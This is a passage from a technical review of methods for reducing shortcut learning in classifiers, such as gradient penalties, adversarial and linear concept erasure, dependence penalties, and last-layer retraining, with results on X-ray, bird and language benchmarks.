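1. Collect images with and without the shortcut, and record the hidden layer's activations a for each.
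2. Compute a direction h that runs from the activations without the shortcut to those with it.
3. Freeze this layer and all earlier ones, so that h keeps its meaning.
4. Train the later layers on the task loss plus λ × (gradient of the output with respect to a, multiplied by h)².

The product in the last step is the slope of the output along h. The developer can restrict the penalty to certain classes. For example, a timestamp should not help a network recognise a fish, but similar features may help it recognise a digital clock.

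The method depends on finding the right direction. The researchers added a shortcut to images and compared the average change in activations with the direction each technique computed. Common techniques such as support vector machines gave a cosine similarity below 0.6, while a simple correlation between activations and shortcut labels gave more than 0.9. Even at 0.9, the part of the change perpendicular to the computed direction is 44% as long as the whole change (√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44), and later layers can still use that part without any penalty.

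In three experiments, the researchers planted a shortcut in one class during training and added it to every test image. For VGG-16, an older image network, brightening the hand X-rays lowered accuracy from 78.8% to 49.8% after ordinary training, but only to 77.7% after RR-ClArC. Adding a timestamp to photographs lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 43.5% after ordinary training, and from 68.5% to 62.6% after RR-ClArC. The penalty of Ross and colleagues raised accuracy with the timestamp to 49.6% but did not improve accuracy on the brightened X-rays, where the mask had to cover the entire image. RR-ClArC also had the highest accuracy on images with the shortcut for the other two architectures, though it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on clean X-rays from 75.1% to 71.1%.

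These are some of the best results for a gradient penalty, and they come from tests that change the input directly. They also show that the gradient can be a poor indicator of the model's behaviour. The researchers measured how often the slope along h was positive, where a fraction near 0.5 suggests that the direction has no consistent effect. On skin lesion images with a message hidden in the least significant bits of the pixels, RR-ClArC brought this fraction to 0.49 for VGG-16, but adding the message still reduced accuracy from 74.3% to 57.0%. Another method, which trains the network on activations with the shortcut added, left the fraction at 0.88 for ResNet-18 with timestamps as the shortcut, yet adding the timestamp lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. The fraction ignores the size of the slope, so it is a weak guide to reliance whether it is near 0.5 or far from it.

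Some variants of RR-ClArC replace the squared product with the cosine similarity between the gradient and h, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). Shrinking every gradient by the same factor would not lower the cosine, so this variant closes one of the loopholes.

### Better saliency maps without better predictions

If gradient penalties worked by moving the model's attention to the right place, models with better saliency maps should also predict better where the shortcut fails. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this with ResNet-18 in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They compared the penalty of Ross and colleagues with two others, GradMask and ActDiff. GradMask penalises the gradient, outside a marked region, of the difference between the two logits. ActDiff penalises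 the difference between a network's representations of an image with and without its surroundings scrambled. They also included a control that only trained on images with scrambled surroundings.

The first experiment used artificial images in which the label depended on the number of crosses but could also be predicted from which corner contained a box. In the test set, the box's position indicated the opposite label. Ordinary networks got the test images wrong, with an AUC of 0. Both gradient penalties prevented this, although training was unstable and the networks never reached the best possible performance. Across all training runs, networks whose saliency maps matched the crosses better also had a higher AUC.

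The link disappeared on chest X-rays. In one dataset, the task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one hospital source. In the other, the task was to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the positive training images showed the chest from one of two views. The test sets reversed both relationships. The overlap in the table compares the marked region with the most salient pixels, using as many pixels as the region contains, and is 1 for a perfect match. The marked region was a circle that left out the edges of the picture for the heart images, and boxes around the signs of disease for pneumonia.

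| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Scrambled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

For pneumonia, GradMask gave the best maps but an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. The network was no longer systematically wrong, but it hadn't learned to detect the disease. ActDiff had the highest AUC, although its maps were slightly worse than the ordinary network's. On heart images where the hospital was unrelated to the disease, GradMask again improved the maps (from 0.48 to 0.55), but the AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94.

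The researchers suggest that the shortcut may not be confined to one part of the image. A different hospital or viewing angle changes the whole X-ray, including the lungs and heart, so a network can focus on the right organ and still use the shortcut. The experiment is therefore a hard test for masks, but it isn't a fair test of every gradient penalty.

The method of Ross and colleagues may also have done poorly for a simpler reason, which is that the penalty was too weak. Viviano and colleagues searched penalty strengths from 0.0001 to 10, whereas Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the size of the penalty depends on the images and on how the code averages over them. But the overlap hardly changed, which suggests the penalty was too weak to alter even the maps.

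### When the wrong regions work just as well

A change in the saliency map can accompany an improvement without causing it. The clearest case is visual question answering, where models often answer from the wording of the question and make little use of the image. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this reliance on wording by giving the training and test sets different distributions of answers. Among yes/no questions, for instance, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test set.

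Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two methods that had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points. Both use the gradient of an answer's probability to measure how sensitive the answer is to each region of the picture. HINT (Human Importance Aware Network Tuning) penalises the model when its ranking of regions differs from a ranking based on human attention. SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning) penalises the model when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does. It also penalises the model when the region that most influences the correct answer influences wrong answers even more.

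The researchers fine-tuned the same pretrained model, UpDn, with four kinds of guidance. The first used the human data. The second inverted the human scores, so that the model had to attend to irrelevant regions. The third assigned random scores once, and the fourth assigned new ones on every pass through the data. The researchers also ran each variant on VQAv2, where answers are distributed similarly in training and evaluation. The figures are averages of five runs.

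| Guidance | HINT, VQA-CPv2 test | SCR, VQA-CPv2 test | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% | 59.4% | 61.5% |

Without any guidance, the model scored 40.1% on VQA-CPv2 and 64.4% on VQAv2. Pointing it to the wrong regions therefore improved its VQA-CPv2 score as much as pointing it to the right ones. In statistical tests, every variant differed clearly from the original model, but variants of the same method did not differ clearly from each other. The variants trained on human data also matched the others in whether they answered correctly on 89.5% to 92.0% of the test set.

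Human guidance had some effect on the gradients. With HINT, the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and human attention rose from 0.01 to 0.10, compared with about 0.05 for random guidance. But for 70% of the HINT model's correct answers, and 80% of the SCR model's, the most influential region was not among the three that mattered most to people.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the gains came from a general regularising effect. All the variants lowered accuracy on the training data, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9% on VQA-CPv2, which weakened the model's tendency to give the most common training answer. To test this, they replaced the guidance with a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero, including the correct one. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CPv2, even though the penalty uses no information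 about the pictures.

The results by question type support their account. With human guidance, HINT raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but only from 12.0% to 13.8% on number questions, which usually require finding and counting objects. Almost all of the gain came on questions where the model could improve just by no longer defaulting to "no".

The same breakdown suggests that human guidance had some use. On the remaining questions, which have more varied answers, SCR scored 48.0% with human guidance and 45.1% with random guidance. Random guidance scored higher on yes/no questions, 74.7% against 70.3%, which made the overall scores equal.

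The shortcut in this dataset is also in the wording of the question, while HINT and SCR act on regions of the picture, so they never penalise the model's use of the shortcut. The finding therefore does not directly apply to penalties whose mask covers the shortcut. In Ross and colleagues' experiment with tiny colour images, changing which pixels the mask covered did change the rule the network learned.

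## Does hiding the shortcut from a representation stop the model from using it?

A gradient penalty measures how the output responds to the shortcut. A representation penalty acts earlier in the network and measures how much information about the shortcut the internal activations contain. The aim is to remove that information so that later layers cannot use it. These penalties need a shortcut label for each training image (land or water) but no mask, so they can also be applied to shortcuts that cover the whole input, such as a patient's sex in a chest X-ray.

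### Training against an adversary

Adversarial removal trains three networks together. An encoder turns the input into a representation z, a classifier predicts the label from z, and an adversary predicts the shortcut s from z. The encoder and classifier minimise

task loss − λ × (adversary's loss)

while the adversary minimises its own loss. Gradient reversal does both in one pass. A layer between the encoder and the adversary passes z forward unchanged, then multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. Each training step therefore improves the adversary and changes the encoder in the direction that makes the adversary worse.

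With cross-entropy, the lowest loss that any adversary can reach is H(s | z), the uncertainty about the shortcut that remains once z is known. The mutual information between the two is

I(z; s) = H(s) − H(s | z)

and it is zero only if z and s are independent. With a perfect adversary, the penalty would therefore equal the mutual information, apart from a constant. A real adversary has a higher loss than a perfect one, which makes the representation look cleaner than it is.

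The method is still in use. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) apply it to predicting the age of mice from gene activity, aiming to make the representation less dependent on attributes such as tissue type.

### The adversary fails, but a fresh probe succeeds

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an adversary's failure to predict an attribute shows that the attribute has been removed from the representation. They trained a small LSTM encoder on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same data. Random guessing would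 be 50% accurate.

| Task and attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary | Probe accuracy, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In all four cases, the adversary's accuracy ended near 50%. Adversarial training removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's score suggested. The fresh probe predicted race even more accurately (59.7%) on 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen.

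As an extreme example, suppose one number in the representation is positive for one group of authors and negative for the other. The encoder can make the current adversary fail by swapping the signs, then swap them again once the adversary has adapted. The information stays in the representation throughout, so a probe trained after the encoder has stopped changing can recover it perfectly.

Stronger adversaries were not a reliable fix. Larger ones helped with gender and age but not with race on the sentiment task. Raising λ to 5 kept the sentiment classifier's accuracy at chance. Using five adversaries at once lowered the probe's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the main task.

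In these datasets the attribute was unrelated to the label, so it was not a shortcut. Elazar and Goldberg also made a version in which race predicted sentiment, and tested the probe on balanced data. The probe's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with one. Larger adversaries worked less well, leaving accuracy at 63.8% to 69.4%, while using five adversaries lowered it to 58.6%.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found similar problems with photographs. Their main task was to classify faces by gender. Adversarial training lowered a probe's accuracy on race from 62.2% to 53.3%, still above the 42.5% from always guessing the most common race. Increasing the penalty strength made race easier for the probe to predict, perhaps because the adversary's loss term came to dominate training.

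A different penalty, based on an estimate of mutual information, removed nearly all the information a probe could recover about the exact type of scene on one dataset, where the main task was to tell indoor from outdoor scenes. The probe's accuracy fell from 31.0% to 2.3%, near the 1.4% expected from guessing, while main-task accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%. But on a task that matched photographs to people, the same kind of penalty cut accuracy from 77.3% to 29.6%.

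All these probe results show whether a representation encodes a feature, not whether the model uses it. When Song and Shmatikov trained a gender classifier only on white faces, a probe could still predict race from the classifier's representation with 62.0% accuracy on a mixed test set. Race cannot have helped the classifier during training, because it never varied.

### Why probe-based removal can damage the core feature

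The opposite error is to remove too much. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, study adversarial removal and null-space projection. Null-space projection starts with a trained model, trains a linear probe to detect the shortcut in its representation, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats. Both methods assume that the probe finds only the shortcut.

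A probe for the shortcut can provably use the core feature too, even when the shortcut's own feature is enough for perfect accuracy. To see why, suppose a representation holds two numbers, b and g. The first, b, is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The second, g, is positive over water and negative over land. Its magnitude is 1 when the background matches the bird and 2 when it doesn't.

A probe for the background could put a weight of 1 on g and ignore the bird. Every example would then have a margin of at least 1, at a squared weight of 1. Weights of 2/3 on g and 1/3 on b also give every example a margin of 1:

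- matching images: 2/3 + 1/3 = 1
- exceptions: 2 × 2/3 − 1/3 = 1

The squared weights now sum to only 0.56. Max-margin training prefers small weights, so it chooses the probe that mixes bird and background.

Deleting this probe's direction changes the first number from b to 0.8b − 0.4g. A classifier that uses only that number gave every waterbird a score of 1 before the deletion. It now gives 0.4 to a waterbird over water and 1.6 to one over land, so the deletion has made it rely on the background. A second round deletes the only remaining direction, which also removes the information about the bird.

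Kumar and colleagues saw both failures in experiments. They started with clean classifiers, trained on data in which the shortcut never varied, so a sound removal method should have left them unchanged. In one dataset, the task was to detect number words in a sentence and the shortcut was sentence length. When length agreed with the label in 80% of the data used for removal, null-space projection made the classifier sensitive to length. By the time its accuracy began to drop, changing the length moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. After further rounds of projection, the classifier was only guessing. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the shortcut, the classifier also ended up guessing at every agreement rate above 50%.

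The "spuriousness score" used to test adversarial removal is the relative difference in accuracy between a model and a clean classifier on examples where the shortcut and label disagree. A score of zero means the model does as well as the clean one on those examples. On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the score but left it well above zero. On two Twitter datasets, it made no significant difference. Adversarial training also made a clean MultiNLI classifier worse, raising its score after a few rounds of training.

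The score can also rise because training has damaged the model, so a high score alone does not prove that the model relies on the shortcut. But on the sentence-length data, where the researchers could change the shortcut directly, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with the change in the model's predictions.

On MultiNLI, the adversary's accuracy stopped falling near the agreement rate, which is the accuracy it can reach from the core feature alone. The adversary can be equally accurate whether the encoder keeps only the core feature or also keeps the shortcut. Kumar and colleagues prove that, when the encoder is linear and sits on top of a frozen representation, an encoder that uses the shortcut can have a larger margin on the main task than one that doesn't, so training may select it.

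### Erasure without a trained probe

*LEACE* (2023) avoids the unreliable probe by calculating what to remove. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure. The paper proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the shortcut. (Here "beat" means reaching a lower loss, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy.)

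The method therefore only has to make those averages equal. It rescales the representation so that the data vary equally in every direction, removes the directions that covary with the shortcut, and undoes the rescaling. Of all linear edits that make the averages equal, this one changes the representation least in mean squared distance. On the data used to calculate the edit, a newly trained linear probe cannot recover the shortcut, which resolves Elazar and Goldberg's objection for linear probes. The method edits a finished representation rather than adding a penalty, but it shows what a perfect linear penalty could achieve.

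The guarantee does not cover other kinds of reader. Suppose a representation holds two numbers, bird and background, each +1 or −1, which agree on 95% of images. Their correlation is then 0.9. Linear erasure deletes the background number and replaces the bird number with bird − 0.9 × background, which takes these values:

| Image | Share of the data | Remaining number |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | 47.5% | 0.1 |
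| Waterbird over land | 2.5% | 1.9 |
| Landbird over land | 47.5% | −0.1 |
| Landbird over water | 2.5% | −1.9 |

The average over water is 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1.9 = 0, and the average over land is also 0, so the erasure has worked as intended. But each kind of image has its own score, so a nonlinear probe can still recover the background perfectly. The background also still affects the output, since moving a waterbird from water to land raises its score from 0.1 to 1.9. A classifier that uses the sign of the score gets every image right, but its margin on the common images is only 0.1, so a little noise would cause errors on them.

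Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, tested a related linear method on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A linear classifier could predict with perfect accuracy whether a word was associated with men or women, but its accuracy fell to 50.2% after the method removed two directions from the embeddings. The researchers say the method does not hide this information from nonlinear classifiers, and they offer an extension based on kernels, which measure similarity in nonlinear ways.

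The problem in the bird example doesn't depend on the particular numbers. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that when label and attribute are associated, an erased representation that keeps a linear signal about the label must also keep one about the attribute among examples with the same label. To see why, suppose the average representation depends only on the bird, with the value m for waterbirds and n for landbirds. Its average is then 0.95m + 0.05n over water and 0.05m + 0.95n over land, a difference of 0.9(m − n). Linear erasure requires this difference to be zero, which forces m = n and removes the linear signal about the bird.

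Their alternative makes the averages equal within each label. In the bird example, it would delete the background number and leave the bird number unchanged. He and colleagues tried both versions on chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After ordinary linear erasure, a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The within-label version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under ordinary erasure, without revealing much more about the tube. They aimed to protect patients' privacy, so they measured what the representation reveals, not how the diagnosis changes when the tube is removed.

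### Giving the shortcut its own part of the representation

Another family of penalties keeps the shortcut in the network but confines it to one place. The encoder produces two groups of numbers, z₁ and z₂. One linear classifier predicts the label from z₁ and another predicts the shortcut from z₂. The penalty then measures the dependence between the two groups, in one of three ways:

- **Distance correlation (dCor)** compares how far apart each pair of images is in z₁ with how far apart they are in z₂, after centring both sets of distances. It runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only if the two groups are independent.
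- **Mutual information neural estimation (MINE)** trains an extra network T that takes a z₁ and a z₂ and returns a score. The average of T over true pairs, minus the logarithm of the average of e^T over mismatched pairs, is a lower bound on the mutual information. Training adjusts T to raise this number and the encoder to lower it.
- **Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** uses a similarity k, which is high for nearby points and close to zero for distant ones. It adds the average similarity within z₁ to the average within z₂, then subtracts twice the average similarity between z₁ and z₂.

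Like an adversary, MINE underestimates the dependence when its network, T, is poorly trained. The other two use fixed formulas and need no extra network.

*Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of such penalties on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) extended the comparison to three datasets and tested each penalty with and without rebalancing.

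### Three datasets with a 95% shortcut

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Morpho-MNIST, handwritten digits | 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick strokes |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Patient's sex |
| OCT, scans of the retina | Drusen, deposits under the retina | An artificial filter that suppresses some fine detail |

Müller and Berens selected training images so that the two labels were about equally common, as were the two shortcut values, and the shortcut matched the label in 95% of images. They tested each model on the dataset's original test images and on balanced and inverted sets, and measured performance by AUC, given here in per cent, where 50 is chance. Like the penalized models, the baseline predicted the label and the shortcut from separate parts of its representation, but it had no penalty on the dependence between those parts.

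For digits, the baseline's AUC was 96 on the original set, 95 on the balanced set and 88 on the inverted set. For X-rays, it was 79 on both the original and balanced sets but 46 on the inverted set, so testing on balanced data alone would have missed the drop. For retinas, it was 99 on the original set, 92 on the balanced set and 74 on the inverted set. None of the original retina scans had the filter, so the score of 99 shows that the task is easy when the shortcut is absent.

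The researchers tested what z₁ encoded with a probe that gives each image the majority label of its 30 nearest neighbours. They ran it on balanced data, so chance accuracy on the shortcut is 50%. In the table below, "probe" is the probe's accuracy on the shortcut and "AUC" is performance on the inverted set, both averaged over five training runs on different splits of the data. Adversarial removal has only one shared representation, so they applied the probe to that instead of z₁.

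| Training | Digits: probe | Digits: AUC | X-rays: probe | X-rays: AUC | Retinas: probe | Retinas: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 88 | 85 | 46 | 84 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 84 | 97 | 67 | 84 | 80 | 90 |
| Adversarial | 59 | 96 | 69 | 64 | 76 | 93 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 55 | 96 | 61 | 72 | 65 | 92 |
| dCor | 64 | 92 | 76 | 49 | 77 | 88 |
| dCor, rebalanced | 52 | 98 | 54 | 85 | 55 | 98 |
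| MINE | 48 | 98 | 52 | 85 | 53 | 97 |
| MINE, rebalanced | 52 | 97 | 50 | 84 | 54 | 97 |
| MMD | 72 | 91 | 82 | 49 | 88 | 82 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 98 | 97 | 60 | 77 | 96 | 93 |

In many rows, models that encoded the shortcut less also performed better. MINE brought the probe close to chance on all three datasets, and its inverted AUC was among the highest each time. Distance correlation with rebalancing did about as well. Every penalty used alone also beat the baseline on inverted digits and retinas.

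On X-rays, though, the distance correlation penalty alone lowered the probe's accuracy on the patient's sex from 85% to 76%, while inverted AUC rose only from 46 to 49. The standard deviation of the AUC between runs was 9 points, so even that small gain is doubtful. The penalty removed some of the encoded shortcut, but the classifier relied just as much on what remained.

The digit results show the reverse. MMD with rebalancing raised the probe's accuracy on stroke thickness from 80% to 98%, yet inverted AUC also rose, from 88 to 97. Rebalancing alone reached the same inverted AUC with the probe at 84%, so the improvement came with rebalancing, and adding the penalty only made the shortcut easier to decode. Some debiased language models also encode more of the shortcut while relying on it less.

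A model that encodes the shortcut less can also perform worse. On X-rays, adding adversarial removal to rebalancing lowered the probe's accuracy from 67% to 61% and the inverted AUC from 84 to 72. Nothing suggests that the adversary helped, although the results varied considerably between runs (standard deviations of 9 points with the adversary and 5 without).

Müller and Berens recommend combining distance correlation with rebalancing. Compared with rebalancing alone, the combination raised inverted AUC by one point on digits, one on X-rays and eight on retinas. Only the retina gain is large, and rebalancing alone varied by nine points between runs on retinas. The combination varied much less, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero.

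The experiments also varied how strongly the shortcut predicted the label. On digits, no method gave a substantial gain until the shortcut agreed with the label in more than 85% of examples. At 98% agreement, MINE and several rebalanced methods gained 25 to 30 points of AUC over the baseline, while distance correlation and MMD without rebalancing gained about 10. On X-rays, adversarial removal without rebalancing got worse once agreement passed 90%. Some penalties therefore fall behind as the shortcut becomes stronger and more dangerous.

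### The right representation still incurs the penalty

One likely reason, which Müller and Berens do not discuss, is that these penalties also penalize dependence that the training data make unavoidable. Suppose the separation on the digits were perfect, so that z₁ contained only the digit's class and z₂ only the stroke thickness. Class and thickness agree in 95% of the training examples, so z₁ and z₂ would still be strongly dependent.

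The penalty can be calculated if class and thickness are each a single number, +1 or −1. For this ideal representation, the mutual information between z₁ and z₂ is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1, and the distance correlation is 0.90. The table compares it with a z₁ that contains both features and one that contains only noise. In every case, z₂ contains only the thickness.

| Contents of z₁ | dCor, 95% agreement | dCor, rebalanced | Mutual information, 95% agreement | Mutual information, rebalanced |
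|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class and thickness | 0.97 | 0.82 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Class only | 0.90 | 0 | 0.71 bits | 0 |
| Noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without rebalancing, removing the thickness from z₁ lowers the distance correlation by only 0.07, and the remaining 0.90 can be removed only by discarding information about the digit. With rebalancing, removing the thickness lowers the distance correlation from 0.82 to zero, so the penalty no longer conflicts with the task. This matches the X-ray results, where the distance correlation penalty did almost nothing alone but had one of the best scores once the data were rebalanced.

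Without rebalancing, a classifier that fully satisfies the independence penalty can be right on at most 55% of the training images, however well it recognises digits. Because its answers are independent of thickness, it labels the same fraction q of thin and thick digits "5–9". The true fractions are 5% for one kind and 95% for the other, so it must be wrong on at least |q − 0.05| of the first and |q − 0.95| of the second. These two error rates add up to at least 0.90, so they average at least 45%.

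This account can still explain why MINE worked without rebalancing, because a penalty can be useful without reaching zero. Removing the thickness lowers the mutual information from 1 bit to 0.71, a larger proportional drop than for distance correlation. At a moderate penalty strength, training can stop there, because any further reduction would lower accuracy on the digits. This is probably what happened. After training with MINE, a probe could read the digit's class from z₁ with 90% accuracy on balanced data but could not read the thickness. Such a representation must still be statistically dependent on thickness in the training data, where class and thickness are correlated.

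MINE may also have succeeded partly because it trained for longer. Müller and Berens updated the estimator network on many batches for each update of the encoder, which makes it harder for the encoder to outpace the estimator, as Elazar and Goldberg's encoder outpaced its adversary. On digits, MINE took 4,451 passes through the data to converge, compared with 536 for distance correlation. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the measure from that of the extra training.

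Penalising the representation's dependence on the shortcut only among examples with the same label would also remove the conflict, because the penalty would then be zero for a representation of the core feature alone. The version of linear erasure by He and colleagues does this, as do versions of MMD conditioned on the label.

### A penalty of zero for two identical copies

MMD has another problem, which rebalancing cannot fix. Müller and Berens suggest that its weak results may come from the sensitivity of kernel measures to how the features are distributed. Their formula as printed points to a more basic cause, because it measures whether z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution rather than whether they are dependent.

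If z₂ is an exact copy of z₁, the two are maximally dependent, but the penalty is essentially zero because the average similarity within z₁, within z₂ and between them is the same, so the three terms cancel. If z₁ and z₂ are instead independent, with z₁ clustered around 0 and z₂ around 5, the similarity between them is low and the penalty is high. Training on this formula can therefore favour a representation that stores the shortcut in both z₁ and z₂ over one that separates it cleanly. To test for independence, MMD would have to compare true pairs of z₁ and z₂ with mismatched pairs, as MINE does.

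This explanation assumes that the benchmark's code computes the formula as printed. The results on retinas fit it well. With MMD and rebalancing, the probe predicted the filter with 96% accuracy from either z₁ or z₂, and the disease with 80% accuracy from z₂, compared with 54% under rebalancing alone, so both parts of the representation contained both features. On digits, the shortcut spread into z₁, but the digit's class hardly spread into z₂, from which the probe predicted it with 58% accuracy. X-rays are the exception, as MMD with rebalancing encoded slightly less of the patient's sex in z₁ than rebalancing alone (60% against 67%), and its inverted AUC was seven points lower.

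## Can a model behave better while the shortcut stays in its representation?

In the comparison by Müller and Berens, some models gave better answers on inverted data even though a probe could read the shortcut from them more easily than before. This is possible because a classifier's last layer usually takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and some of those weights can be zero.

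### One representation, two classifiers

Suppose an encoder reduces each photograph to two numbers, b and g. The number b is +1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if it looks like a landbird, and it is right for 90% of images. The number g is +1 over water and −1 over land, and it matches the label on 95% of the training images. The labels are equally common, and b and g make their errors independently. The last layer that fits the training data best computes

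2.20b + 2.94g

where the weights are ln(0.9/0.1) and ln(0.95/0.05). Since g has the larger weight, the model follows the background whenever bird and background disagree. It is right on 95% of the training images but on none of those where the background points to the wrong label.

Refitting the last layer on balanced data, where the background matches the label half the time, changes the weight on g to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the model computes 2.20b. It classifies 90% of images correctly on either background, and swapping the background never changes its output. The encoder hasn't changed, so a probe can still read the background from g with perfect accuracy.

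A linear last layer can ignore the shortcut even when the same units encode both features. Suppose the encoder outputs b + g and b − g, where b is the core feature and g is the background. Both outputs depend on the background, but their sum does not. More generally, changing the shortcut moves the representation in some direction, and the last layer ignores the change if its weights are perpendicular to that direction. It can still use the core feature unless both features move the representation along the same line.

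### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) turns this idea into a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR). DFR trains a network normally, discards its last layer and freezes the rest. It then fits a new last layer by logistic regression on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. An L1 penalty helps the new layer drop irrelevant features. The shortcut does not predict the label in balanced data, so L1 does not favour it here, although it can in other settings when a shortcut combines several causes.

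The table shows worst-group test accuracy. Unlike Group DRO, DFR needs group labels only for the small balanced dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points. Since the encoder was frozen, all the improvement came from reweighting features that ordinary training had already produced. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of the logits for its background alone and its bird alone, as in the two-number example.

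A network trained without any images of birds over the wrong background could still recognise birds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94.0% when the birds appeared on plain grey. However, the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so much of its knowledge of birds may have come from there.

Retraining the last layer did not always work in a test on networks without pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half as the shortcut and a harder picture in its bottom half as the core feature. When the digit matched the label on every training image, networks scored 0% on their worst group before retraining. Retraining the last layer still gave high accuracy if the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label 99% of the time, retraining came close to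 the best possible accuracy for all three kinds of picture. A network may therefore fail to learn the core feature when it is much harder than the shortcut and the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. The collages on which spectral decoupling failed had both properties.

The last layer can also lack information about the core feature that earlier layers encode. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore retrain a classifier on features from every layer and report higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

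Retraining only the last layer reduced a network's preference for texture over shape, but by less than training a whole network did. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, an ordinary ImageNet network chose the object that matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

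### How much of a method's gain comes from the last layer?

Retraining the last layer can also test whether a method has taught a network better features. If it has, the network should keep its advantage after both it and an ordinarily trained network receive new last layers. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) ran this comparison on six datasets of images and text. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with Group DRO. After retraining, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%, so the whole 22-point advantage had come from the last layer.

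The other datasets gave similar results. After retraining, neither Group DRO nor reweighting the training examples beat ordinary training by more than one or two points. The last layers of the best Group DRO models were already close to optimal, so retraining did not improve these models, except on satellite photographs, where it also adapted the model to newer images.

Weight decay also acted mainly on the last layer. On CelebA, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about five points below the best setting, but the highest afterwards. Weight decay seemed to improve the features themselves only on satellite photographs.

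Waterbirds is a weak test of feature learning, as Izmailov and colleagues point out. A network trained on ImageNet and never on Waterbirds reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group with only a new last layer, which left other methods little room to improve the features. Training mattered more on the other datasets, but the methods still gave similar results. The study did not test penalties on saliency maps or representations, so those might change the features more.

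The shortcut stayed in the representation. A linear classifier could predict the background from the representation of a Waterbirds network trained in the ordinary way, with a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, about the same as for predicting the type of bird.

### Three ways to discount what a shortcut explains

Some methods from language research discourage biased predictions without restricting the representation. They change the task loss instead of adding a penalty. Each starts with a biased model, which may be given only the shortcut, be very small, or be trained on few examples. The probability p that this model assigns to the correct label is high on examples that the shortcut explains.

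- **Reweighting** multiplies each example's loss by 1 − p. An example with p = 0.9 counts a ninth as much as one with p = 0.1.
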